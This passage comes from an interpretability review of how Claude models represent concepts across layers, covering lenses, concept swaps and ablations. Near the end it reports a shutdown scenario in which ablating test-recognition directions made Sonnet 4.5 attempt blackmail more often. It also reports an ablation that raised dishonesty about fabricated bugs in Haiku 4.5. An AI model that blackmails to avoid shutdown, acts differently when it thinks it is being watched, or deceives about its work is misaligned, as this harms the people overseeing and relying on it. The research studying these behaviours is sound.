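$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

The blended token is country B at α = 0, country A at α = 1, and an equal blend that no real text contains at α = 0.5. The researchers used 16 pairs of single-token country names in 40 sentences. For each of the 640 combinations, they raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the blended token at every sampled layer.

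They then measured where each activation lies between the two pure cases. If $h_\ell(\alpha)$ is the activation at layer ℓ, its projection share is

$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}.$$

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. It equals α at the embedding, because $e(\alpha) - e(0) = \alpha(e_A - e_B)$. It would stay equal to α at every later layer if the layers only multiplied the embedding by a matrix and added a constant. Any difference from α therefore comes from nonlinear processing inside the model.

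In the early layers, the share rises smoothly and roughly in proportion to α, so a blend that is 30% France looks about 30% French. But from about L38, the activation lies close to one country or the other and switches between them at a threshold value of α. The switch stays about as sharp through the rest of the network.

The researchers measured sharpness by the transition width, which is how much α has to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. If the share equals α, the width is 0.8. In Sonnet 4.5, the width falls steeply from about L21 to L42. This decline spans a fifth of the network, and L38 is near the end of it. The result supports the idea that something changes in the region where the lens statistics rise, but it doesn't single out L38.

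The researchers also split each activation into the part along the two countries' J-lens vectors and what remained after they removed the activation's top 16 J-lens vectors. The transitions in both parts sharpened over the same layers, so the change affects much more than the directions that the J-lens can label. The transition in the J-lens part was slightly narrower and reached its minimum width sooner.

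An average share of 0.5 could mean that the model was undecided in every trial, or that it chose A in half the trials and B in the other half. To tell which, the researchers looked at individual trials at the value of α that was most ambiguous on average for each pair. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the network, most shares were near 0 or 1 in the J-lens part, but many were still near 0.5 in the rest of the activation. By the middle of the band, the shares in both parts had split into two groups.

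The readouts changed in a similar way. In the first layers, neither country's name ranked high. A few layers later, the names began to appear when the input was a pure country, but not when it was a blend. By L38 they appeared even for the most ambiguous blends. Early J-lens readouts can therefore show a concept, at least when the token is itself the concept's name.

### Does the choice happen at a particular depth?

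A sharp switch doesn't require one special layer that makes the decision. Suppose that each of several layers pushes the share slightly towards the nearer end, according to

$$g(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3.$$

This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and changes 0.4 to 0.352. One such step narrows the transition width from 0.80 to 0.61, and four more narrow it successively to 0.43, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.13. A gradual process can therefore produce behaviour that looks all-or-nothing a few layers later. The fall between L21 and L42 could have arisen this way.

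Depth alone doesn't have this effect, though. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended pairs of activations taken after the first layer and measured how far the final output moved. For two prompts that differed only in their last word, they computed

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A))\rVert,$$

where *A* and *B* are the two activations at the last token and *F* runs the remaining layers on the first prompt. With "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same phrase ending in "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. With more similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost steadily. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions.

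They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The jumps became sharper during training and were sharper in larger models. The researchers found similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma. So models learn to make these choices, and the blended countries in Sonnet 4.5 are probably not peculiar to that model.

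The stable regions don't show where in the network the choice happens. Gurnee and colleagues cite them as a finding about middle-layer representations, but Janiak and colleagues' main experiments made the blend after the first layer and measured the result at the end. One further test made the blend after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, which has 28 layers. The curve was smoother but still had a clear jump, so the last 21 layers can still turn a blend into a choice. The curve would also be smoother if each layer sharpened it a little, since fewer layers remained after the blend.

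Dehaene and Naccache compare this result with ignition, the sudden entry of a stimulus into awareness, but they don't yet consider ignition fully demonstrated in Claude. Two differences from the brain experiments support their caution. First, a person shown the same borderline stimulus many times will notice it only sometimes, whereas the two groups in Sonnet 4.5 come from different sentences and country pairs. Second, the blend tests only which of two concepts wins, while their proposed experiment with image contrast would measure how strong a single concept must be to enter at all.

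### Missing concepts or an unsuitable lens

Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for the empty readouts in the first third of the network. The early layers may not yet hold concepts that the model could put into words. Or they may hold such concepts in a form the J-lens can't read, because the lens relates each layer to the final one, and the early layers are furthest from it.

The J-lens misses some information in the first layers. The embedding of a country's name identifies the country, and the model's answers depend on it. Yet in those layers, the J-lens didn't rank the country's name high even when the input was a single country rather than a blend. A low rank there therefore can't be evidence that the information is absent.

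Stable regions may be one reason early-layer readouts are noisy. If most early activations lie well inside a stable region, the tiny changes that the J-lens measures have little effect on the output, even where replacing the activation completely would have a large one. But normalisation removes the overall size of the effect, so a weak response would hide a concept only if other directions influenced the output more. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

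Probes also find a good deal of information before L38. Busigin and Pinter note that, in Kaplan and colleagues' account, whole words become decodable at their last piece in early-to-middle layers. Busigin and Pinter fitted a single direction to early activations that predicts whether the model will reconstruct a split word by the end of the network. Given one word that the model reconstructs and one that it doesn't, the direction ranks them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in natural text. The early peaks in the informal Llama experiments described earlier included properties such as edibility, not just word identity.

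These results show that early layers contain more than meaningless fragments, but they are weaker evidence that the lens is missing concepts of the kind found in the middle band. The direction that predicts successful reconstruction measures how well the model has assembled a word, not which word it is. The model could also get the fact that an apple is edible almost directly from the token "apple", without inferring anything from context. Activation patching shows that the model uses early information about word pieces, but mainly to build the word.

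Nobody has shown that an early layer holds an inferred step, such as Mars in a question about the colour of a planet, in a form the model could report. The arithmetic test on Opus 4.5 is evidence against this, at least for one prompt. In that test, which didn't use J-lens vectors, changing the intermediate result 21 had no effect until well into the band. The blended countries are weaker evidence. They show that the early layers keep an ambiguous input ambiguous, but a layer could represent two countries at once and still represent both as countries.

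Both explanations are probably partly right. Early layers hold the identities of words and names, along with some of their properties, and the J-lens reads these badly. Concepts that depend on combining several parts of the text mostly come later, because the model has to build their components first. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the lack of content is real or an artefact of the lens, and they allow that part of the model's real workspace may operate in layers where their method finds nothing.

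A lens with a nearer target could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could measure how a change at L20 affects L45 rather than the final layer, then read the result with the J-lens for L45. If inferred concepts appeared at L20, and swapping them there changed the model's answers, the original lens would have missed them because the final layer was too far away. If only nearby words appeared, that would suggest the concepts had not yet formed at L20.

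## What late layers do, and why concepts give way to the next token

Most concepts haven't formed yet in the early layers. They have formed by the late layers, but few layers remain that could use them. In the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readout switches from concepts to the next token, partly because of the architecture.

### What the last vector is for

The model uses the last vector at each position only to compute the token scores. Since the unembedding matrix is the same for every input, the information that picks out the right token must already be in the vector.

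No attention head reads the last layer's output, because no layer comes after it. The heads in each layer read the vectors that the previous layer produced, at the current position and earlier ones.

The last layer can still influence later positions through the token the model picks and adds to the text. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, while the vector contains thousands of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a significant bandwidth constraint. While the model is reading a prompt, the last layer can't influence later positions even this way, because the prompt already supplies the next token.

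Training has the same asymmetry, although it adjusts every layer to reduce errors in next-token prediction. A middle layer's output at one position can reduce errors there and at later positions, because attention heads in later layers can read it. No attention heads follow the last layer, so its output affects only the prediction at its own position, and training does not push it to keep concepts for later use.

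A leftover concept can even do harm. Suppose the last vector is *p* + *c*, where *p* favours the right next token and *c* is a concept that the model was using earlier. Ignoring the rescaling, the score of a token with unembedding vector $u_w$ is

$$z_w = u_w\cdot p + u_w\cdot c.$$

If *c* points towards "orange", the second term raises the score of "orange" whether or not the word fits the sentence. Late layers must then remove *c* or outweigh it.

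Strictly, this argument applies only to the last layer. In a model with 50 layers, four would remain after L92, and they could still use a concept. The architecture therefore explains why concepts lose their value towards the end, but not how many layers the change takes.

### How neurons raise and lower scores

An MLP neuron adds its output weights *o* to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation *a*. Ignoring the rescaling and any later layers, this changes the score of each token by

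$$\Delta z_w = a\,(u_w\cdot o).$$

When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes tokens whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction to *o* and suppresses those whose vectors point the opposite way. The same formula applies to neurons in earlier layers, but their output passes through more layers that can transform it. In the last few layers, most of a neuron's effect on the logits is direct.

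Suppose "orange" has a score of 12 and "edly" has a score of 10, so "orange" is about 7 times as likely as "edly". A late neuron has an activation of 5, and its output weights have an inner product of 0.5 with the vector for "edly" and −0.8 with the vector for "orange". The neuron therefore adds 2.5 to the score for "edly" and subtracts 4 from the score for "orange". The scores are now 12.5 and 8, which makes "edly" about 90 times as likely as "orange".

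Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a neuron that lowers the scores of all fruit words makes every other word more likely, even if it raises no word's score. A model can therefore discard a concept before computing which word to predict instead.

A neuron can also lower the model's confidence through the final rescaling, without changing its first choice. If the neuron writes a large vector in a direction that barely matches any token, the scores before rescaling hardly change, but the residual stream gets longer, so the rescaling shrinks all the scores. If it halves them, the gap of 4.5 between "edly" and "orange" becomes 2.25, and "edly" is only about 9 times as likely as "orange".

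The weights of Sonnet 4.5 fit the idea that late neurons act on the output, though they don't show how much of that effect is suppression. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with SAE features and found the closest alignment with J-space features late in the middle band. They suggest that the model is preparing its response there. But one of their tests kept only each neuron's best match, and another squared the strength of each match, so neither separates neurons that promote a word from neurons that suppress it.

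### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They applied the J-lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly", where the correct next token, "edly", is unrelated to fruit.

At some intermediate layers, the top tokens described the side task in general terms: "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine", "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". "Orange" was the top token across a range of layers, sometimes with "lemon" near it. In the final layers, the readout switched to "edly".

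The fruit words came from the instruction rather than the sentence. In many similar trials, the concept almost never appeared in the readout when the researchers gave no instruction about it.

They repeated the test, asking the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the token "ook", the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven", and again ended with the next token. In another example, they asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" stayed near the top of the readout until the last few layers, where the next token replaced them.

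A researcher who looked at just the final layers would see only that the model was copying a sentence. The representation of "orange" doesn't have to persist in those layers, because attention heads at later tokens can still read the middle-layer vectors at the token "ook".

These readouts don't show whether late layers remove "orange" from the residual stream or leave it there and write a stronger "edly", because "orange" would fall down the ranking either way. Tracking the raw inner product with the J-lens vector for "orange" through the last layers could help distinguish the two, since the inner product would fall only if the model removed the concept.

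### Naming a concept and avoiding it

The readout switches late, but the model starts preparing its output earlier. An experiment on naming and avoiding a word shows this most clearly.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that implied a concept without naming it. One implied France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which the model gave the implied word a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it.

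Next, they removed the part of the residual stream along the implied concept's J-lens vector, either at L38 to L54 or at L75 to L92. Both ranges lie inside the middle band.

| Layers where they removed the concept | Asked to name it | Asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| L38 to L54 | Almost no change | The model says the word about five times as often |
| L75 to L92 | The model says the word less often | The model says the word even less often than before |

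At L75 to L92, the direction for "France" behaves like a signal to output the word, and removing it makes the word less likely under either instruction. The direction at L38 to L54 behaves like information about what the sentence describes. The model needs that information to avoid the word when told to, so it produces "France" more often when the direction is removed there.

The model can still name France after losing this direction at L38 to L54. The edit removes only one direction at some of the layers, and the clues are still in the prompt, so later layers could work out the country again or get it from a part of the activation that the edit didn't change. This may happen too late for the step that steers the model away from the word.

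Any edit might make a model worse at avoiding a word, so as a control the researchers made an equally large edit along the vector for a different concept from the same category. This had a similar but significantly smaller effect. The fivefold increase also started from a low rate, because the researchers kept only items on which the model rarely failed.

The experiment shows that the label alone is ambiguous. If "France" ranks first at L80, the model may be representing the concept of France or preparing to output the word. The experiment doesn't show where the change from one role to the other happens, because it left out the layers between L54 and L75.

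### Other signs of early preparation

In the experiment where the model thinks of a sport and then names it, Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens scores of ten possible answers with the model's final scores for them. Across 14 categories, the two rankings were usually highly correlated, and the correlation rose towards the end of the band. This matches the slow rise in next-token accuracy across the band.

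The researchers also had to avoid disrupting output preparation when they removed J-space content. In one set of tests, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position but kept those for any token among the model's top ten predictions, because removing them might have deleted the answer. In another set, they edited only L38 to L54, because edits at later layers tended to make the responses incoherent.

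Their oracle lens suggests that the amount of preparation depends on the token. This method trains a second model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to approximately a given activation. At most positions in Haiku 4.5, the phrases looked like upcoming text. After "for k" in a piece of code, for example, they formed a plausible rest of the line. At full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, the phrases often read like comments on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase equated this with "my own deletion".

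The phrases came from L67, well inside the band. But the oracle lens builds on the template lens, which sometimes shows the answer too soon, so some of the upcoming text in the phrases may reflect the method. This doesn't easily explain why the comments cluster at punctuation and the ends of messages, since the oracle lens did not learn to distinguish between tokens. The choice of token may matter as much as the choice of layer when looking for concepts.

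### Final-layer vectors as summaries of a text

Engineers often use the vectors from a model's last layer to represent a whole text, for example to sort messages by topic or to find similar sentences. If late layers specialise in predicting the next token, these vectors should work less well than vectors from the middle layers.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layer by Layer* on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which included classifying texts, grouping them and reranking search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

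The pattern held for three very different designs. Pythia is a transformer that predicts the next token. Mamba also predicts the next token, but it is a state-space model, which carries information through the text in a running state instead of using attention. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

The designs differed more in how their representations changed with depth. One of the researchers' measures, matrix-based entropy, describes how widely the token vectors of a prompt spread across different directions. If $p_i$ is the share of their total squared length that lies along the *i*-th principal direction, the version they mostly used is

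$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

*S* is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when the four shares are equal. It falls to about 0.17 when the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, because the vectors nearly all lie along one line.

In models that predict the next token, this entropy fell markedly in the middle layers, forming the "compression valley". It changed much less in BERT. The same valley appeared in image models that predict an image piece by piece, so the researchers attribute it to the training objective and not to language.

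They offer two explanations for the advantage of intermediate layers. The last layer can become too specialised for the training objective, and the middle layers balance keeping useful information with discarding noise. The first explanation fits the structural argument well. The valley can't be the whole explanation, because intermediate layers also did better in BERT, which barely has a valley.

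### Combining all the layers

Choosing one layer may be unnecessary if a small network can combine them all. In *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026) averaged the token vectors at each layer into one vector. Without changing the language model, they trained a graph neural network to combine these layer vectors. Each vector was a node in the graph, and connected nodes exchanged information.

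They compared two graphs. One connects every layer to every other. The other, a Cayley graph, gives each node only four connections but still keeps all nodes within a few steps of each other. The Cayley version did best overall. On classification, it beat the last layer by an average of 33 percentage points and the best single layer by 25.

They also trained a small MLP on the last layer alone, and the results suggest that those gains don't mean the last layer lacks information. The table shows averages over four models, from Pythia 410M to Qwen3 8B. The second column covers five classification tasks. The third covers STSBenchmark, which measures how well predicted similarity between two sentences correlates with reference ratings.

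| Representation | Classification accuracy | Similarity score (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 55% | 38 |
| Best single layer | 63% | 54 |
| Trained MLP on the last layer | 80% | 35 |
| All layers, Cayley graph | 88% | 60 |

On classification, the MLP achieved about three-quarters of the 33-point gain using only the last layer, so most of the gain comes from extra processing rather than from the other layers. The last layer must still contain much of the information about topic and intent, in a form that needs some processing to extract.

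On sentence similarity, however, the MLP didn't help at all, while choosing a better layer raised the score from 38 to 54. Either the last layer has lost some of the information this task needs, or the MLP failed to learn to extract it in a way that worked on new sentences.

Ulanovski and colleagues also estimated that all layers of Gemma 2 2B contributed about equally to the Cayley version's predictions. Adding information about which layer each vector came from made the network less accurate in most cases.

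This result shows that every layer holds information useful for sorting texts, which is a weaker property than being reportable and widely used, so it need not conflict with a privileged middle band. Neighbouring layers share most of their content because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so no single layer is likely to dominate. Averaging over tokens also hides much of what happens at particular positions. And classifying a message by topic may require little more than knowing which words it contains, which even the first layer can provide.

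### When late layers are the right place to look

Late layers are poor places to look for unspoken concepts, but they are useful for other purposes. The logit lens works well there without any fitting. The last layers show most directly which word the model is about to choose and which words compete with it. Late layers are also a good place to stop a model from saying a word, since removing the word's direction at L75 to L92 worked under both instructions in the naming experiment.

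A lens that finds concepts well isn't always good at predicting the model's next word. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the template lens to the final layer, the model's next word was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time, even though they counted only words in the lens's vocabulary.

Late layers can also show how much computation a prediction takes. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens at every layer while models solved difficult maths and science problems. For each generated token, they found the first layer at which the lens's prediction came close to the final one, and they called the token a deep-thinking token if that layer was in the last 15% of the layers.

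In one answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 36 layers, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers. Tokens that followed "+" or "=", and the answer "13", settled in late layers. When the model repeated "13", the repeated token settled in an earlier layer than the first.

The researchers then sorted each model's answers into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and compared the groups' accuracy. Across eight model settings and four sets of problems, the correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.687, compared with 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence and −0.594 for answer length. However, each correlation is based on only five points, and the share's correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative, as with Qwen3-30B-Thinking on one maths competition (−0.657).

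This is evidence that something important can still happen late, but it doesn't show that the last few layers do the reasoning. In Sonnet 4.5, the last 15% of the network would start at L85, so about half of it would lie inside the middle band. Since the logit lens often misses content in earlier layers, a late change in its prediction may be the first visible sign of work those layers did. Chen and colleagues record the first close match, so a prediction that comes close early and then moves away still counts as settled.

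### The unclear boundary

L92 marks where the output comes to dominate the readout, but it can't cleanly separate concepts from outputs if output preparation starts inside the band. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a better definition could separate the two more cleanly.

Part of the difficulty is that the J-lens has only one vector per token at each layer, so "France" gets the same label whether it is the topic of a sentence or the next word. The researchers' rule for identifying output features among SAE features relies on behaviour instead, but its 10% threshold is a choice, and the same feature could represent a concept in one context and predict the next token in another.

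The structural argument suggests another way to separate them. The average Jacobian combines a vector's effect on its own position with its effect on later ones:

$$J_\ell^{\text{self}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad J_\ell^{\text{future}} = \mathbb{E}_{t'>t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

At the last layer, the second matrix is zero because no later attention head can carry information to another position. The researchers already considered lenses based on each matrix. Measuring how the second matrix shrinks with depth would show where a layer's content stops affecting later tokens, without relying on how the readouts look.

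A measure based on later positions could miss some concepts. When the model uses the concept of Mars to predict "red" at the last token of a question, Mars may affect only the prediction at that position, even though it is a concept and not an output. The effect on later positions might also shrink gradually over many layers, in which case any single boundary would be a matter of convention.

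## Causal tests of what the middle band carries

If a model reasons with the concepts in its middle band, editing a concept there should change its answer predictably. The France-to-China edit did this for four questions about one country. Gurnee and colleagues ran similar edits on many more prompts, checked whether other representations of the same concept worked equally well, and recorded where the edits failed.

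### How a coordinate swap works

Their main tool is the coordinate swap. Suppose the model is using concept *s* and the researchers want to replace it with concept *t*. They put the J-lens vectors for the two concepts side by side in a matrix and work out how much of each the residual stream *h* contains:

$$V = [\,v_s\;\;v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{+}h.$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, so the two entries of *c* are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ whose sum comes closest to *h*. The researchers exchange these entries to get $\sigma(c)$ and write the result back:

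$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Anything in *h* at right angles to both vectors stays as it was.

For example, let $v_s$ = (1, 0), $v_t$ = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (3.6, 0.8). The coordinates are (3, 1), because 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8). Exchanging them gives (1, 3), so the new vector is 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 2.4).

The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap between the two concept vectors. If we instead measured each concept by projecting *h* onto its vector, each projection would also count part of the other concept. The projections are similar, 3.6 for *s* and 2.8 for *t*, although *h* contains three times as much of *s* as of *t*. Using them in the same formula would move *h* only to (3.28, 1.44), which still contains more of *s* (2.2) than of *t* (1.8).

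Multiplying out the formula shows when a swap can work:

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

The size of the edit depends on how much more of *s* than of *t* the vector contains. If the J-lens vector for *s* captures little of what the model is using, the swap has little effect. The researchers sometimes multiply the edit by a factor α to strengthen the swap.

Researchers usually apply the swap at every token position and across a range of layers, because attention heads could otherwise bring the original concept back from an unedited position. Most of these swaps therefore test several layers of the middle band together and can't isolate the effect of any one layer.

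### Changing an unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider and then recall how many legs it has. Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's representation of "spider" for that of "ant", the top answer became 6.

The same method worked on a planned rhyme. Given a first line ending in "night", the model finished the couplet with "coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of the second line. After a swap from "fight" to "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

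In another prompt, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the readout, and swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". In a similar test, the model had to choose between A and B after learning whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. The readout contained words such as "repeat" or "switch", and exchanging these strategies between the happy and sad prompts reversed both choices.

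The researchers ran a broader test on 50 two-hop questions, which require one unspoken step before the answer. They replaced each original concept with a random one from the same category and counted a success only if the answer that matched the replacement ranked first. An edit that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce that answer. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

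These swaps might also succeed because the J-lens vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". In that case, the edit would insert the answer directly, and the model wouldn't need to look anything up. To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer at different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

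That is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer. The finding may not hold for every model, since the outside replication on Qwen 3.6 27B had weaker results.

### Splitting a concept in two

A successful swap shows that the model uses a J-lens direction, but the rest of the concept's representation might work just as well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about [concept]", recorded the residual stream just before the response, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts.

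They then split each concept vector into a J-space part, made from up to 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. They scaled all the edits to the same size and repeated the test in which the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and names it.

For two-hop questions, a vector for each intermediate concept was built from prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different things about it. The J-space part of each vector used 25 J-lens vectors and typically held 10% to 15% of the variance.

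| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: replacement reaches the top five | Two-hop question: matching answer ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | No effect | 6% |

The two columns use different measures of success, so figures can be compared only within a column. In both columns, the small J-space part had a much larger effect than the remainder.

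In the last row, the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their unedited values. This stops later layers from computing the new concept from the remainder and writing it into the J-space. The effect almost disappeared, so they conclude that the remainder acted mainly through the J-space.

But holding those coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place. If the question concerns China and the edit pushes the remainder towards France, the J-space part still represents China. The drop from 28% to 6% might partly reflect the J-space part overriding the remainder when the two conflict. The J-space part would still be more important, but this would not prove that the remainder cannot affect the answer independently.

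In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and began its reply with a claim to have detected one. Without any injection, the model was most likely to name "elephant", a word that already ranked high in the readout at a comma in the user's message. When they injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" during that message, the model named lightning instead. It did not say the word earlier in its reply, so the vector wasn't just forcing the word out at the first opportunity. The J-space parts of concept vectors worked nearly as often as pure J-lens vectors, while the remainders produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

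The naming results are partly true by construction. If we ignore the final normalisation, a small change δ to the residual stream raises a token's average score by $v_w \cdot \delta$, where $v_w$ is that token's J-lens vector. For a fixed length of δ, this product is largest when δ points along $v_w$. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* explains, the J-lens vector is therefore the steepest first-order steering direction for its token, averaged over contexts. We should therefore expect these directions to be good at making the model say a word.

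Scaling the edits to the same size doesn't remove this advantage. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow, so two edits of equal size at L40 may differ greatly in size by L80.

The two-hop results are less circular because the model has to produce something other than the swapped word. The lens selects a direction that promotes "China", but its definition does not require that direction to help the model produce "Beijing". The difference between 61% and 28% is therefore better evidence of a privileged role than the larger difference for naming.

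### Tasks that don't depend on the J-space

Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text fluently and detect a change of language without relying on the J-lens direction for that language, as the Spanish passages showed.

Gurnee and colleagues found a different pattern with line lengths. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage broken into lines of a certain width and asked it to continue. The model broke its new lines at about the right column, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. But no numbers appeared near the top of the readout. When the researchers instead asked for the number of characters, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt and the model answered "46". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model answered only "F", for "forty-six".

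They then applied a swap that replaced every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties. The reported count changed to 65 and the first letter to "S", while the line breaks stayed where they were. Results were similar across 11 passages.

The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than the unchanged Spanish. Under the swap formula, an edit does little when the original concept is nearly absent, so this swap may not have changed much in the continuation task. With the Spanish passages, the word was present and the swap still made no difference. The count's absence from the readout while the model was using it is more informative than the unchanged line breaks.

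How the model has to use a piece of information seems to determine whether its name enters the J-space. In one pair of prompts, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the word, Sonnet 4.5 chose a suitable adjective, but "adjective" never ranked high in the readout. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" or related words ranked near the top at three positions in the same passage. The same contrast appeared with verb tense, British spelling, register and tone.

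An instruction can also change the label without changing the underlying representation. In one test, the model read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine that it was Python. Other tests did the same with tense, part of speech and capitalisation. The imagined property's name typically rose in the lens scores by several standard deviations. But readings from probes for the properties themselves, with the probes' J-space parts removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of normal. Text that really had the property moved those readings by three to six standard deviations.

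### Removing many concepts at once

Swaps test one concept at a time. To find out which abilities need the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues used the broad ablation, which removes the most active J-lens directions except those for likely next words. They ran it at three strengths by varying the number of layers ablated.

The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near-perfect to near zero. It changed most next-token predictions on ordinary text much less. The predictions it disrupted tended to depend on something the model had inferred from the wider passage, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist behind a species name. The model's continuations were still plausible, but more generic.

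The researchers then tested the ablations on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest ablation had essentially no effect on Sonnet 4.5's ability to answer multiple-choice exam questions, find the odd one out, extract answers from a passage, classify sentiment or judge whether a sentence was grammatical. But with that ablation, the model did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, trivia, summaries, translation, sonnets, two-hop questions and decoding a simple cipher.

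The division between automatic and flexible tasks doesn't fit this list perfectly. Trivia questions and multiple-choice exams both test factual knowledge, but the ablation lowered performance only on trivia. It may mainly harm tasks where the model must produce an answer, and spare those where it can choose from given options. This can't explain everything, because the ablation harmed performance on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Writing the steps requires more text, but the model then doesn't have to hold the intermediate results internally.

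Removing the ten strongest directions at L38 to L54 also made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 use much less experiential language when narrating their own stream of consciousness, while control edits of the same size had little effect. The same shift occurred when the models described another person's experience, such as opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years, so the effect is not specific to self-description. Story quality fell only modestly.

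A narrower ablation can test whether particular concepts influence a longer piece of behaviour. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds material it could use to blackmail the executive who plans to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before it replied. After researchers removed a set of directions for such words from the middle band, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still declined to blackmail in most cases, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its behaviour.

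Another experiment tested the same ablation on two versions of Haiku 4.5. The researchers had trained one version to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. Even without any interruption, this training lowered its score for dishonesty about fabricated software bugs from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised that score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original version's score at 0.25, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

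### Where swaps fail

Swaps worked much less reliably when Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one concept could serve many functions. They tested four functions, such as a country's capital or currency, for each of these categories: countries, months, animals and number words. The matching answer ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps.

Countries accounted for 42 of those successes, in 48 attempts. Months sometimes worked, animals rarely did, and number words failed in all 48 attempts. The success rate excluding countries was 24% (34 of 144). The claim that many computations read the same J-lens direction therefore depends heavily on the country results.

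Some of the failed swaps were probably too weak. In these cases the model usually kept its original answer, but the matching answer often appeared further down its list of candidate answers. Doubling the strength increased the number of successes from 76 to 101. As the swap formula predicts, success also depended on how closely the residual stream aligned with the original concept's J-lens vector before the edit.

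The researchers discuss two possible explanations for weak alignment in the case of number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for those words don't match. In the Sonnet 4.5 arithmetic example, swaps worked for the intermediate results but not for the inputs to the first sum, which is consistent with both explanations.

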